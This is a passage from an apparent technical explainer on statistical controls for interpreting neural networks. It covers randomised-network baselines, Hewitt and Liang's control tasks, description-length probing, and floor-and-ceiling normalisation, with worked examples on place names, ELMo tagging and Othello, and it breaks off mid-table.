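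Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, were most accurate in the middle layers, as earlier work had found. Only those layers beat the randomised networks, and by a much smaller margin than they beat a baseline that always guesses the most common label. Much of the information about a word's part of speech is available from the word itself; for example, "the" is never a verb.

The third task was a version of Gurnee and Tegmark's place-name experiment on Pythia-160m, a small language model. This time Méloux and colleagues kept the trained word embeddings (the vectors that represent each token before the first layer) and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45 for latitude and longitude, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the gap was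 about 25 times the spread among the random networks.

They conclude that the model learns to encode space beyond what its embeddings contain. The comparison with random layers doesn't establish this. Random layers made the coordinates harder to read, lowering the score from 0.45 to 0.38, so trained layers that passed the embeddings along unchanged would beat them by a wide margin. To support the conclusion, the trained layers would have to score above 0.45. The random networks' scores also hardly varied, so even a small difference from them could be highly significant.

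### What each null can rule out

A high score on a random network doesn't show that the trained network lacks the structure. Méloux and colleagues note that, in their part-of-speech result, the other layers still contain the information, and the test measures only what training added. The trained network may even rely heavily on information that was easy to read before training. Also, if the random network already scores 95%, the trained one can score at most five points higher.

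Untrained networks do not always score well, either. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched three language models for small groups of activation numbers that detect a given feature. The AUROC was 0.76 to 0.84 on the trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 on untrained copies. The paper attributes the untrained copies' excess over 0.5 to similarities between words that survive the random layers.

Each comparison therefore supports a different conclusion:

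| Null model | What a clearly higher score rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | A lucky sample, or a probe that only fits noise | The input's words may predict the target without the network's help |
| Shuffled labels, best layer each time | A lucky choice of layer as well | The same |
| All weights random | That the input, the architecture and a trained probe are enough | The trained embeddings may contain everything the probe found |
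| Trained embeddings, random layers | That the embeddings are enough after random layers have scrambled them | The trained layers may only preserve the embeddings |
| Partly trained network | That the score was already as high at that stage of training | What the later training added |

*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) uses a variant that retrains the embeddings for the task in both networks. Only the layer weights then differ, so retrained embeddings cannot explain the gap.

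Méloux and colleagues also suggest rotating the activations at random. This can test a claim about individual neurons, because a rotation mixes them together. It doesn't help test a linear probe, because rotating the probe's weights to match gives exactly the same score.

### Earlier findings that survived randomisation

Work on saliency maps popularized the testing of interpretability methods on random networks. Saliency maps highlight the pixels a classifier supposedly relied on, and for years researchers judged them largely by whether they looked right. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. If a map explains what the network learned, it should change as randomization erases that learning.

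Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, did not change even when every weight was random. Simple gradients and GradCAM did change. A third group gave mixed results. With Integrated Gradients, for example, the outline of a bird stayed visible after much of the network was random, but the pattern of positive and negative values no longer correlated with the original.

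In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the network had learned nothing general about digits. The method's maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. Someone judging these maps by eye could have mistaken an object's outline for evidence about the classifier.

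Failing this test is weaker evidence against a method than it first appeared, because the result of a randomisation test depends on the data as well as the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects and trained networks to recognise only one. Guided Backpropagation, like simple gradients, highlighted the relevant object, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. When an image contains a single object, the edges and the relevant pixels are in much the same place, so the original test could hardly distinguish highlighting one from highlighting the other.

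More recently, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) represented concepts as vectors in the space that the model Gemma-2B uses to choose its next token. The paper reported that hierarchies appear as right angles, with the vector for "animal" perpendicular to the step from "animal" to "mammal". It also reported that categories such as kinds of animal form the corners of a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle.

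In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues reran the same code on concepts that should not behave this way. Categories of randomly chosen, unrelated objects gave the same right angles and simplices. So did joy and sadness, which one would expect to point in opposite directions. The patterns even appeared when the researchers replaced the model's token vectors with random ones.

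Part of the explanation is a step called whitening, which rescales the token vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. If there are at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening makes the vectors essentially perpendicular to each other. Take three tokens a, b and c with perpendicular vectors of length 1, and represent an invented category by their average, m = (a + b + c)/3. The step from the category to one of its members is then perpendicular to the category:

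m · (a − m) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

This holds for any three tokens, even unrelated ones. Gemma-2B has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening cannot make them all perpendicular. But the cosine of the angle between two random vectors in its 2,048 dimensions is typically only about 0.02, where 0 is a right angle. The simplices have a similar explanation, since among a few random points in so many dimensions, one almost never lies inside the shape formed by the others.

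Golechha and colleagues showed that these patterns are not evidence of a learned hierarchy, but Gemma may still have one. Because the measure gives the same result for mammals and for random objects, it cannot show whether Gemma has learned a hierarchy, though a better measure might. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) argues that such geometry comes from which words appear together in text. If so, at least some of it is learned rather than just a side effect of high dimension.

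### What randomised networks cannot fix

Méloux and colleagues list misleading results of this kind for most interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders and causal methods. They sort the underlying problems into four types:

- **Estimation error.** The result depends on the sample, the random seed or an uncorrected search, as with the sentiment correlations in the random BERT.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when a linear probe predicts an hour that the network stores on a circle.
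- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **Estimand/claim mismatch.** This is the mistake already described, as when a researcher treats decodability as evidence that the network computes a concept.

Ordinary statistics can handle estimation error, and comparisons with null models reveal much of the mismatch between measurement and claim. Null models do little to resolve non-identifiability, which Méloux and colleagues consider the deepest problem. In the invented example about truth, a probe for truth and a probe for matching cities and countries could both beat every random network, and only the negated sentences distinguished them.

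Méloux and colleagues also respond to the suggestion that the field needs better methods, not more statistics. They reply that many of the better methods are statistical fixes, which researchers have introduced one at a time. They also point out that even if a network runs one true algorithm for interpretability to discover, as some researchers believe, the evidence still has to single that algorithm out. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always do so, because many equally small and incompatible ones can remain. They argue that the extra computation is a poor excuse for not using null models, since several need at most one extra run of the network, and 20 of them are enough to reach p < 0.05. They exempt exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses, not test them.

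Their reply to pragmatists, who judge an explanation by whether it is useful, is less complete. They say that a test of usefulness can also produce dead salmons if it has no null model or estimate of uncertainty. They are right about uncertainty, since a monitor's measured accuracy may be luck. But if a probe on a random network caught false statements as reliably as one on the trained network, the monitor would still work. The result would refute any claim about what the trained network had learned, and it would suggest that a text classifier that needs less compute could do the same job.

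A claim about the network itself requires more than beating a null model. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a common test for matching sparse-autoencoder features to concepts correctly rejected every null feature. But when the experimenters removed the accepted features from the network, only some removals had effects specific to the matching concept.

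## Control tasks and the capacity of the probe

A probe is itself a trained model, and a flexible one can learn to work out its target instead of finding it in the activations. This can easily happen in part-of-speech tagging. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, and a word's activation usually reveals which word it is. A probe with enough weights can therefore identify each word and memorise its tag from the training sentences. It will also score well on held-out sentences, because they contain mostly the same words, even if the network does not distinguish nouns from verbs.

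Shuffling labels example by example doesn't detect a probe that has memorized a label for each word, because such a probe also fails when the same word has different labels in different places. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes for a three-way classification task had accuracies between 69% and 91% on real labels and averaged 33%, or chance, on shuffled ones. This result rules out a lucky fit but doesn't rule out that the probes memorized word labels.

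### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed random labels that a lookup table can learn. For part-of-speech tagging, the procedure is:

1. For each word type (each distinct word, however often it occurs), draw one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags drawn more often.
2. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, in training and test sentences alike. If "dog" draws "adverb", it is an adverb everywhere.
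3. Train one probe on the real tags and another of the same design on the random tags, using the same activations.
4. Subtract the held-out accuracy on random tags from the held-out accuracy on real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

The random tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

Two probes can be equally accurate but work differently. Suppose that half the words in a text are nouns and half are verbs, and that nine in ten words of the test text also occurred in training. The first probe reads a single number from each activation. This number tends to be high for nouns and low for verbs, and the probe gets 90.5% of words right. The second probe stores a tag for every word in the training text. It also gets 90.5% right, because it is correct for 95% of familiar words (a few, such as "love", can be either)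 and half of the unfamiliar ones.

On the control task, the first probe drops to about 50%, because the one number it uses is unrelated to the random tags. The second rises to 95%, because random tags never depend on context and it can now get every familiar word right. The selectivity is 40.5 points for the first probe and −4.5 points for the second. A negative selectivity means that memorising random labels was easier than predicting the real ones.

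Hewitt and Liang ran the test on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers that take context into account. Their second task was to predict which word each word depends on grammatically. In the control version, each word type is randomly assigned to always point to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. Because this task involves pairs of words, they replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, which combines two activations through a single table of weights.

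| Task | Probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency | Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

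Adding a hidden layer to the probe raised part-of-speech accuracy by 0.1 points but lowered selectivity by 21.5 points. The probe with one hidden layer had about a million weights, compared with about 46,000 for the linear probe. Even the linear probe learned enough random tags to get 71% right, so linear probes can memorise too. On dependencies, the hidden layers raised accuracy by three to five points, but the same probes memorised so well that it is hard to tell how much of this gain came from ELMo.

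Researchers had mostly tried to limit the capacity of large probes with dropout, which sets random parts of a probe's inputs and hidden layers to zero during training. Hewitt and Liang found that this did not reliably help. With 40% dropout, the larger part-of-speech probe became slightly better at memorising, and its selectivity fell from 4.2 to 3.4. Dropout did help the bilinear probe, whose selectivity rose to 16.7. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better, lowering control accuracy from 92.8% to 80.6% but accuracy on the real task only from 97.3% to 97.2%.

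### Why selectivity also depends on the network

A linear probe predicts parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second, with 97.2% accuracy against 96.6%. Selectivity gives the opposite ranking, 26.0 for the first layer and 31.4 for the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, so a probe there can rely on it more. This fits the six-point drop in control accuracy from the first layer to the second. But that drop accounts for the whole gain in selectivity, so the gain is no evidence that the second layer represents parts of speech better. Probes on the second layer still got about 65% of the random tags right, so they had plenty of information about word identity.

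Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) raised this dependence as an objection in *Probing via Prompting*. Hewitt and Liang had written that only the probe can learn a control task. If so, control accuracy should be about the same whichever network supplies the activations. Li and colleagues compared GPT-2 with a copy whose weights were random. A probe with two hidden layers got 69.6% of the random tags right on the trained network and 45.7% on the random one. A linear probe got 48.8% and 35.8%.

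Control accuracy fell furthest for their own method, from 74.5% on the trained network to 7.7% on the random one. This method trains a short prefix to put in front of the input so that GPT-2 itself outputs the tag, without a separate classifier. On the trained network, it had the lowest selectivity of the three methods. Yet it was the least able to learn real tags from a random network, where it got 13.1%, barely more than always guessing the most common tag. The two checks therefore give different answers about which method does the most learning of its own. Selectivity is easiest to interpret when comparing probes on the same activations. When the layer or network changes as well, accuracy on the real tags and accuracy on the control task both matter, and their difference alone can mislead.

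Selectivity can exceed the probe's own score. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) followed probes through the training of two Pythia language models. For a word's depth in the grammatical tree of its sentence, selectivity rose steadily during training but stayed negative, because word identity was easier to read than depth. For targets based on how often tokens occur together, they kept the test sequences out of the training set. The control probes could not predict labels for new sequences and had a negative R², so subtracting that negative value made selectivity higher than the real probe's R².

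Keeping training and test words separate also prevents the memorising that control tasks are meant to detect. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how language models count letters, therefore argues that control tasks do not apply to its probes. This is right for lookup tables, which have no entries for new words, but other shortcuts could still work. Longer words tend to contain more of any given letter, so a probe that read only a word's length could beat guessing on new words.

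### The case for the best-performing probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however large. They take the purpose of probing to be measuring how much information activations contain about a target:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the target, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation R is known. We can't compute the second term directly, but a probe's cross-entropy (its average log loss in bits) is never lower than H(T | R). Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and the best probe gives the tightest bound. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a probe that finds the structure in the activations.

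The argument implies, as Pimentel and colleagues themselves conclude, that a perfect probe would reveal something about language but nothing about the network. A network computes its activations from the sentence, so they cannot contain more information about parts of speech than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, which is almost certain, the activations cannot contain less either. We therefore know before training a probe that the activations contain as much of this information as the sentence does, and the same is true of every network that keeps sentences distinct, including an untrained one.

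Pimentel and colleagues also object to penalising memorisation, which is part of knowing a language, and to control tasks that remove the ambiguity of real words. In one of Hewitt and Liang's examples, the probe with a hidden layer often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, perhaps because it combined clues that ELMo had kept separate. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the linear probe makes more errors overall, so it is more likely to mislead. It seems to matter less whether the control degrades the activations, as theirs does, or uses random labels. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) finds the two equivalent as long as the control is random.

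The usual reply is that researchers want to know how easily the information can be extracted. Pimentel and colleagues showed why this matters by comparing BERT's activations with fastText vectors, which represent each word without its context. In theory, BERT's activations contain at least as much information about parts of speech. Yet in six of eleven languages, large probes recovered slightly less from BERT (0.13 bits less in Turkish). Since the theory rules out a real deficit, the probes must have had more trouble learning to extract the information from BERT with limited data. Pimentel and colleagues accept ease of extraction as a sensible goal and call for a rigorous definition, but do not attempt one.

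### Measuring ease of extraction in bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) offers such a measure: the fewest bits in which a sender who has both the activations and the labels can transmit the labels to a receiver who has only the activations. Without a probe, each of 45 equally likely tags takes log₂ 45, or about 5.5, bits. If the two share a probe, a tag to which the probe assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is about 0.04 when p is 0.97.

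The receiver does not have the trained probe, however, and sending its weights would also cost bits. The online code avoids this by having both sides train the same probe as the labels arrive. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels at full cost. Both sides train on those labels, the sender uses the resulting probe to encode the next block, and they retrain on everything sent so far. The amount sent roughly doubles each time until the receiver has all the labels. The total cost is

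L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ₊₁ | xᵢ₊₁)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. The activations and labels of the next block are xᵢ₊₁ and yᵢ₊₁. A probe that needs many examples predicts the early blocks badly, and this makes the code longer even if the probe ends up very accurate.

Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo part-of-speech experiment with a probe with two hidden layers. Sending all the tags without a probe would have taken about 5,100 kilobits.

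| ELMo layer | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Real code (kilobits) | Control code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors, no context) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones. A random tag depends only on the word, but a real tag can depend on context, which layer 0 lacks, so the probe could not distinguish the noun "love" from the verb. The random tags still took 75% more bits to send, because the probe had to learn each word's tag separately. Words with similar vectors often share a real tag, so a few examples help the probe predict the tags of many words.

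Code length on the real task also helps compare ELMo's layers. It is shorter for the first layer (96 kilobits against 115), which agrees with accuracy but not with selectivity. Changing the random seed could reverse the small difference in accuracy, but the code lengths stayed well apart. Voita and Titov also tried ten probe designs at layer 0. The real tags had a shorter code than the random tags in all ten, even though eight of the probes were more accurate on the random tags.

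Researchers still use online codes to evaluate probes. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies one to the forecasting model Chronos and counts a probe as selective only if it shortens the code for the real task but not for a control task. Belinkov notes that code length still depends on the type of probe and the dataset, so it is not a fixed measure of how well a network encodes a property.

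### Choosing between linear and nonlinear probes

A linear probe is the sensible default for claims about what a network has made easy to read. Barez and colleagues recommend the least flexible probe that works, and they cite a result showing that even a randomly initialised network can appear to implement an algorithm of the researcher's choice if the mapping is complex enough.

Nonlinear probes memorise their training data especially easily. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), 591 two-layer probes fitted their training examples almost perfectly, but only 165 generalised reasonably well to the test set. The other 426 had memorised the training examples.

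However, linear probes can miss information. Even after Hewitt and Liang adjusted every probe for selectivity, their probe with two hidden layers predicted dependencies more accurately than the bilinear probe (92.8% to 91.0%), though the probe with one hidden layer was slightly less accurate than both (90.5%). A bilinear probe may miss some of ELMo's syntactic information, just as a linear probe cannot fully read an hour of the day stored on a circle.

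Training both a linear and a nonlinear probe can show whether the choice between them matters. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), nonlinear probes were more accurate but led to the same conclusions. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used a nonlinear probe to check a linear probe's low accuracy of 56.0% at one layer. The nonlinear probe reached 52.5%, so the linear restriction was probably not the reason for the low score. If only the nonlinear probe succeeds, the researcher needs further evidence that the network, and not the probe, does most of the computation.

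The advice from Pimentel and colleagues to use the most accurate probe is more persuasive for a monitor, which only has to work well on new data.

### Controls for numbers and positions

Control tasks were designed for words and categories. For continuous targets, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, use a ratio. They train a probe on the real targets and another on randomly permuted ones, and compute

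error reduction = 1 − (error on real targets / error on permuted targets)

A value of 0 means the probe does no better than on permuted targets, and 1 means it makes no errors. If the errors are squared and the control probe only learns to predict the average, the value equals R².

An overfitted control probe can make the error reduction much higher than R². The earlier probe fitted to random numbers had an R² of about −1 on new examples, so its squared error was about twice the variance. If the same kind of probe has an R² of 0.2 on the real targets, its error reduction is 1 − 0.8/2, or 0.6. Liétard and colleagues found a similar problem when predicting countries' populations with linear probes. GPT-2 had the highest error reduction of the six models they compared, despite having the largest error, because its error on permuted targets was so high.

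Permuting the targets also does not test memorisation the way word-level control tasks do. If each country appears on only one side of the split, nothing the probe learns from the permuted training targets helps it on the test set. The control then measures chance performance, including the drop caused by overfitting.

A control should preserve the shortcut that the researcher is worried about, which may be position in the sequence rather than the word itself. In *Refit the Probe*, which studies sequence tasks such as tracking parity, the control moves the labels of a whole sequence to another sequence, so labels that are common at a given position stay common there. Control probes did no better than guessing from position alone, while the real probes scored between 94% and 100%.

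In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) controlled for position in the chain of thought. They saved the activation at each token of the chain and inserted it into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the model answered correctly. Linear probes predicted this label with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B, across 25 tasks. But early activations are more likely than late ones to be recovering, so a probe might do well just by estimating position.

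They used two controls. The first gives each position one random label for all questions, much as Hewitt and Liang did with words. Control probes reached an AUROC of about 0.6, so the activations reveal something about position. The second shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which keeps the success rate at each position the same but randomizes which questions succeed there. This control is more relevant because it measures how much position helps predict the actual labels. Position helped only a little, with average AUROCs of 0.55 for Llama and 0.53 for Qwen, and the real probes scored higher in all 50 combinations of model and task.

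### Real patterns that selectivity misses

The second control also has a gap, because some questions may be easy to recover from almost any activation in their chain. A probe could score well by recognising these questions, without distinguishing the recovering activations within a chain. Shuffling labels across questions removes this pattern too, so the control probe can't exploit it, and the real probe's advantage counts as selectivity. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested their probes on held-out questions, which stops a probe from memorising particular questions but not from learning what easy ones have in common.

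The same gap exists in other control tasks. Random labels break every relationship between the activations and the target, so a probe can outperform the control by finding any of them, even a rough one. When Liétard and colleagues trained probes to locate cities, the nonlinear probes reduced the error by 42% to 67% compared with permuted coordinates. Yet typical errors in the coordinate experiments were still 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres, and Liétard and colleagues describe the predictions as relatively accurate only at the level of continents.

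In the invented example about truth, the probe labelled 88% of the balanced sentences correctly. Suppose the researcher now gives each city-country pair a fixed random label, and a new probe of the same kind gets 55% of these labels right. The selectivity of 33 points is good evidence that the original probe did not simply memorise pairs. But the probe had learned whether the city and country belong together, a real pattern but not the one she claimed. Description length would not have revealed the mistake either, because the labels for truth and for matching are identical in these sentences and so have the same code.

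## Reading a score against a floor and a ceiling

Control tasks and shuffled labels help rule out chance and memorisation, but a probe can pass both by reading something that is easy to compute from the input. Garg proposes comparing every score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score that a stated set of simple inputs can reach, and the ceiling is the highest score that the full input allows. Without them, an R² of 0.6 has no fixed meaning. It may reflect only the simple inputs, but if those inputs reach 0 and no predictor could beat 0.6, the probe has recovered all that can be predicted from the input.

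### The share of the headroom

Let T be the target, I the full input and O the simple inputs, which are part of I. Garg defines the reference points as

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Here Var(T | O) is the variance that remains in the target for someone who knows O, and E averages it over all inputs. Each reference point is therefore the R² of the best possible predictor of any kind. The gap between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

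U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

With a floor of 0.4 and a ceiling of 0.8, an R² of 0.6 recovers half of the headroom. The earlier correction for a probe that identifies only a city's continent uses the same formula, with the share of variance between continents as the floor and 1 as the ceiling.

A probe can score below the floor, because a network may discard some of the simple inputs. A score at or below the floor does not show that the activations hold anything more than O. The ceiling is a true limit for an artificial network, because its activations cannot contain more information than its input.

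### Noisy labels and noisy neurons

A ceiling can lie below 1 because the input does not fully determine the target, or because the labels contain errors. Birth years that were off by about 10 years limited even a perfect probe to 0.89. If nobody knows how large the errors are, repeated measurements can help. Suppose two people rate the same texts for sentiment, and their errors are independent and equally large. The correlation r between their ratings is then the share of the variance that is not error, so no probe can expect an R² above r against one person's ratings. Averaging the ratings of n people raises the limit to

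n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If r is 0.6, the limit is 0.6 for one rater and 0.86 for the average of four.

Neuroscientists use the same idea when they test models that predict brain activity. They present a stimulus several times, and the part of the response that repeats sets a "noise ceiling" that no model can exceed. Garg's ceiling is more general in one way, because it also falls when the input contains little information about the target.

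The ceiling is less strict for brains than for artificial networks, however. In one of Garg's examples, a probe reads an animal's brain activity to predict how the force on its hand changes after a sudden push. The probe recovers 72% of the headroom for one direction of force and 53% for the other. The brain may hold information about the arm that nobody measured, so a probe could in principle score above the ceiling calculated from the measurements.

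### When the score falls because the data changed

Garg tested the method on simulated meta-analyses, for which both reference points can be calculated exactly. A meta-analysis combines several studies of the same effect. In the simulation, each study's estimate is off for two reasons: its sample is limited, and the true effect differs somewhat from study to study. Each study reports the variance due to sampling, but the variance between studies (the heterogeneity) is hidden. The right weight for a study is

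weight = 1 / (sampling variance + heterogeneity)

If two studies have sampling variances of 0.1 and 0.4, the first should get four times the weight of the second when the heterogeneity is 0, but only 1.5 times when it is 0.5. To combine the studies well, a network therefore has to infer the heterogeneity from how much the estimates differ.

Garg trained small transformers to predict the underlying effect from 32 studies and probed them for the logarithm of the total weight. The sampling variances alone set the floor, and the variances and estimates together set the ceiling. Garg then switched to data in which sampling error was the larger source of variance. For the largest network, the results were:

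| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The probe and the best possible predictor both did worse on unfamiliar data, and the probe recovered about the same share of what was available. The first row alone therefore doesn't show that the network's representation got worse.

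Headroom shrinks if the target stops depending on the hidden quantity, which raises the floor, or if the data stop revealing that quantity, which lowers the ceiling. Here the ceiling fell by 0.35 and the floor rose by only 0.08, so most of the loss came from the lower ceiling. When the floor rises, a raw score could rise too, even if the network has inferred nothing more, because the simple inputs have become more informative.

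The network's prediction error rose twelvefold while the share stayed steady, so the steady share does not mean that the network coped well. Its error went from 3% higher than that of an estimator that is told the heterogeneity to about twice as high. Garg did not calculate the lowest error possible without knowing the heterogeneity, so it is unclear how much of that increase the network could have avoided.

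A similar effect appears in real data. Garg probed scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single cells, for how precisely a gene's activity can be measured across a set of cells. That precision depends on the sequencing depth (roughly, how many of a cell's RNA molecules the machine reads) and on how much the gene's activity truly varies between cells. Predicting the precision from depth alone gives the floor. The probe's R² was 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another, but the floors were 0.60 and 0.13, and the ceiling was 0.97 for both. The probe therefore recovered similar shares of the gap between floor and ceiling, 57% and 52%. Across four datasets the share ranged from 28% to 57%, so scGPT captures only part of the biological variation.

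### Gain over a baseline

The older practice of subtracting a baseline's score from a probe's can hide what a network adds. Suppose half of a target's variance depends on which word appears and the other half, independently, on its context. If an activation contains only the contextual half, a probe on it scores 0.5. A baseline that sees only the word also scores 0.5, so the difference is zero.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this problem by training one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the activation combined. The second probe's gain over the first is what the activation adds. In the example, the second probe scores 1, so the gain is 0.5.

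They used this method to compare the two contextual layers of ELMo, the language model from the control-task experiments, with its context-free word vectors as the baseline. For parts of speech, the gain over the baseline by plain subtraction was 0.20 bits of information for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. The conditional gains were 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the original gap between the layers was information about the word itself that the second layer no longer held in an easily readable form. In the larger model RoBERTa, information about parts of speech seemed to fade in the later layers, but the part missing from the word vectors persisted much deeper. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning did not change the pattern.

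Conditional probing has no ceiling, which matters when the data change. In the meta-analysis experiment, Garg found that the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31 under the shift. The headroom, estimated with the same kind of linear probe, fell from 0.62 to 0.33, so the ratio of gain to headroom was about 0.95 both before and after. Without the headroom for comparison, the drop in gain would again look like a worse representation.

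The two methods therefore work well together, because the joined probe measures everything the network adds and the ceiling shows the most it could have added.

### Place names and dates

Garg also computed floors for four well-known claims about language models, using only the text or list of moves each model received. The floor has a slightly different meaning here, because a place's name nearly always identifies the place and so in principle contains as much information about the location as the model's full input. The floor measures what a small predictor can learn from the spelling of the names in the probe's training set, and the headroom is what the language model adds through its own knowledge or computation. Garg set the ceiling to 1 because no one can estimate how well a name determines a location for a predictor with unlimited knowledge.

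Gurnee and Tegmark ran six datasets through Llama-2, including the American places described earlier. The other five covered places worldwide, places in New York City, the years historical figures died, the release dates of songs, films and books, and the dates of news headlines. Garg's predictor for these datasets used only how often each run of two to four characters occurred in the text.

| Target | Floor from spelling | Probe R² (smallest / largest Llama-2) | Share of headroom |
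|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 70% / 77% |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 63% / 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −17% / 4% |
| Years of death | 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 46% / 58% |
| Release dates | 0.16 | 0.79 / 0.89 | 75% / 86% |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 21% / 54% |

The spelling floors are surprisingly high because some names and headlines contain obvious clues to the place or date. About a quarter of the world places had a state or province in their name, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". One headline describes pilgrims as "Socially Distanced", which dates it to the pandemic. Even so, the probes for world and US places scored well above the floor, so spelling does not explain the result.

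It could explain the New York result. Gurnee and Tegmark expected low scores there because most of the places are obscure. They noted that the largest model did relatively well and suggested that even larger models might form detailed maps of cities. But the largest model's score of 0.36 lies within the floor's 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37, and the smallest model's score lies below that interval. Many New York names contain a borough or a number, and a larger model may make better use of this information.

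Their own test on unseen regions supports the same conclusion. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, this error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when they left the place's country out of the probe's training data. In New York, leaving out the place's borough raised the error from 0.26 to 0.43, which is close to random guessing.

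Llama-2 may still have a map of New York despite these results. Its activations might hold some geographic information that the spelling lacks, even if they have lost much of the information in the spelling. A probe trained on the spelling and the activation together could test this.

A floor based on spelling also leaves out another simple source of information, how often words occur together in large amounts of text. Gurnee and Tegmark cite work from 2009 onwards that recovered the approximate relative positions of cities from such statistics. One study found the layout of Middle-earth in the text of The Lord of the Rings. They note that this work covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. A floor that included co-occurrence counts would probably still be higher than one based on spelling. Comparing the probe's score with it would instead test whether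 the model's geography goes beyond what simple counting could extract from similar text.

### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs flip to the player's colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed only the squares played, without the board or the rules. The network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When they excluded one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02%, so the network had not just memorised games.

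They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time on the trained network and about 27% of the time on an untrained one. For nonlinear probes, the error was as little as 1.7% on the trained network and about 25% on the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network represents the board, but not linearly.

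Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the representation became linear when they labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. With these labels, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy on the same network, compared with about 75% for black and white. The network predicts moves for both sides under the same rules, so the relative labels are the natural ones for its task. Converting "mine" to "black" means reversing the answer on every other move, which a linear probe cannot do.

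Garg's most informative floor records which player placed each disc and how long ago, but ignores every flip. A probe can beat it only by capturing what the flips add. The ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. Garg also tried two simpler floors:

| Simple inputs | Floor | Linear, black/white | Nonlinear, black/white | Linear, mine/theirs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
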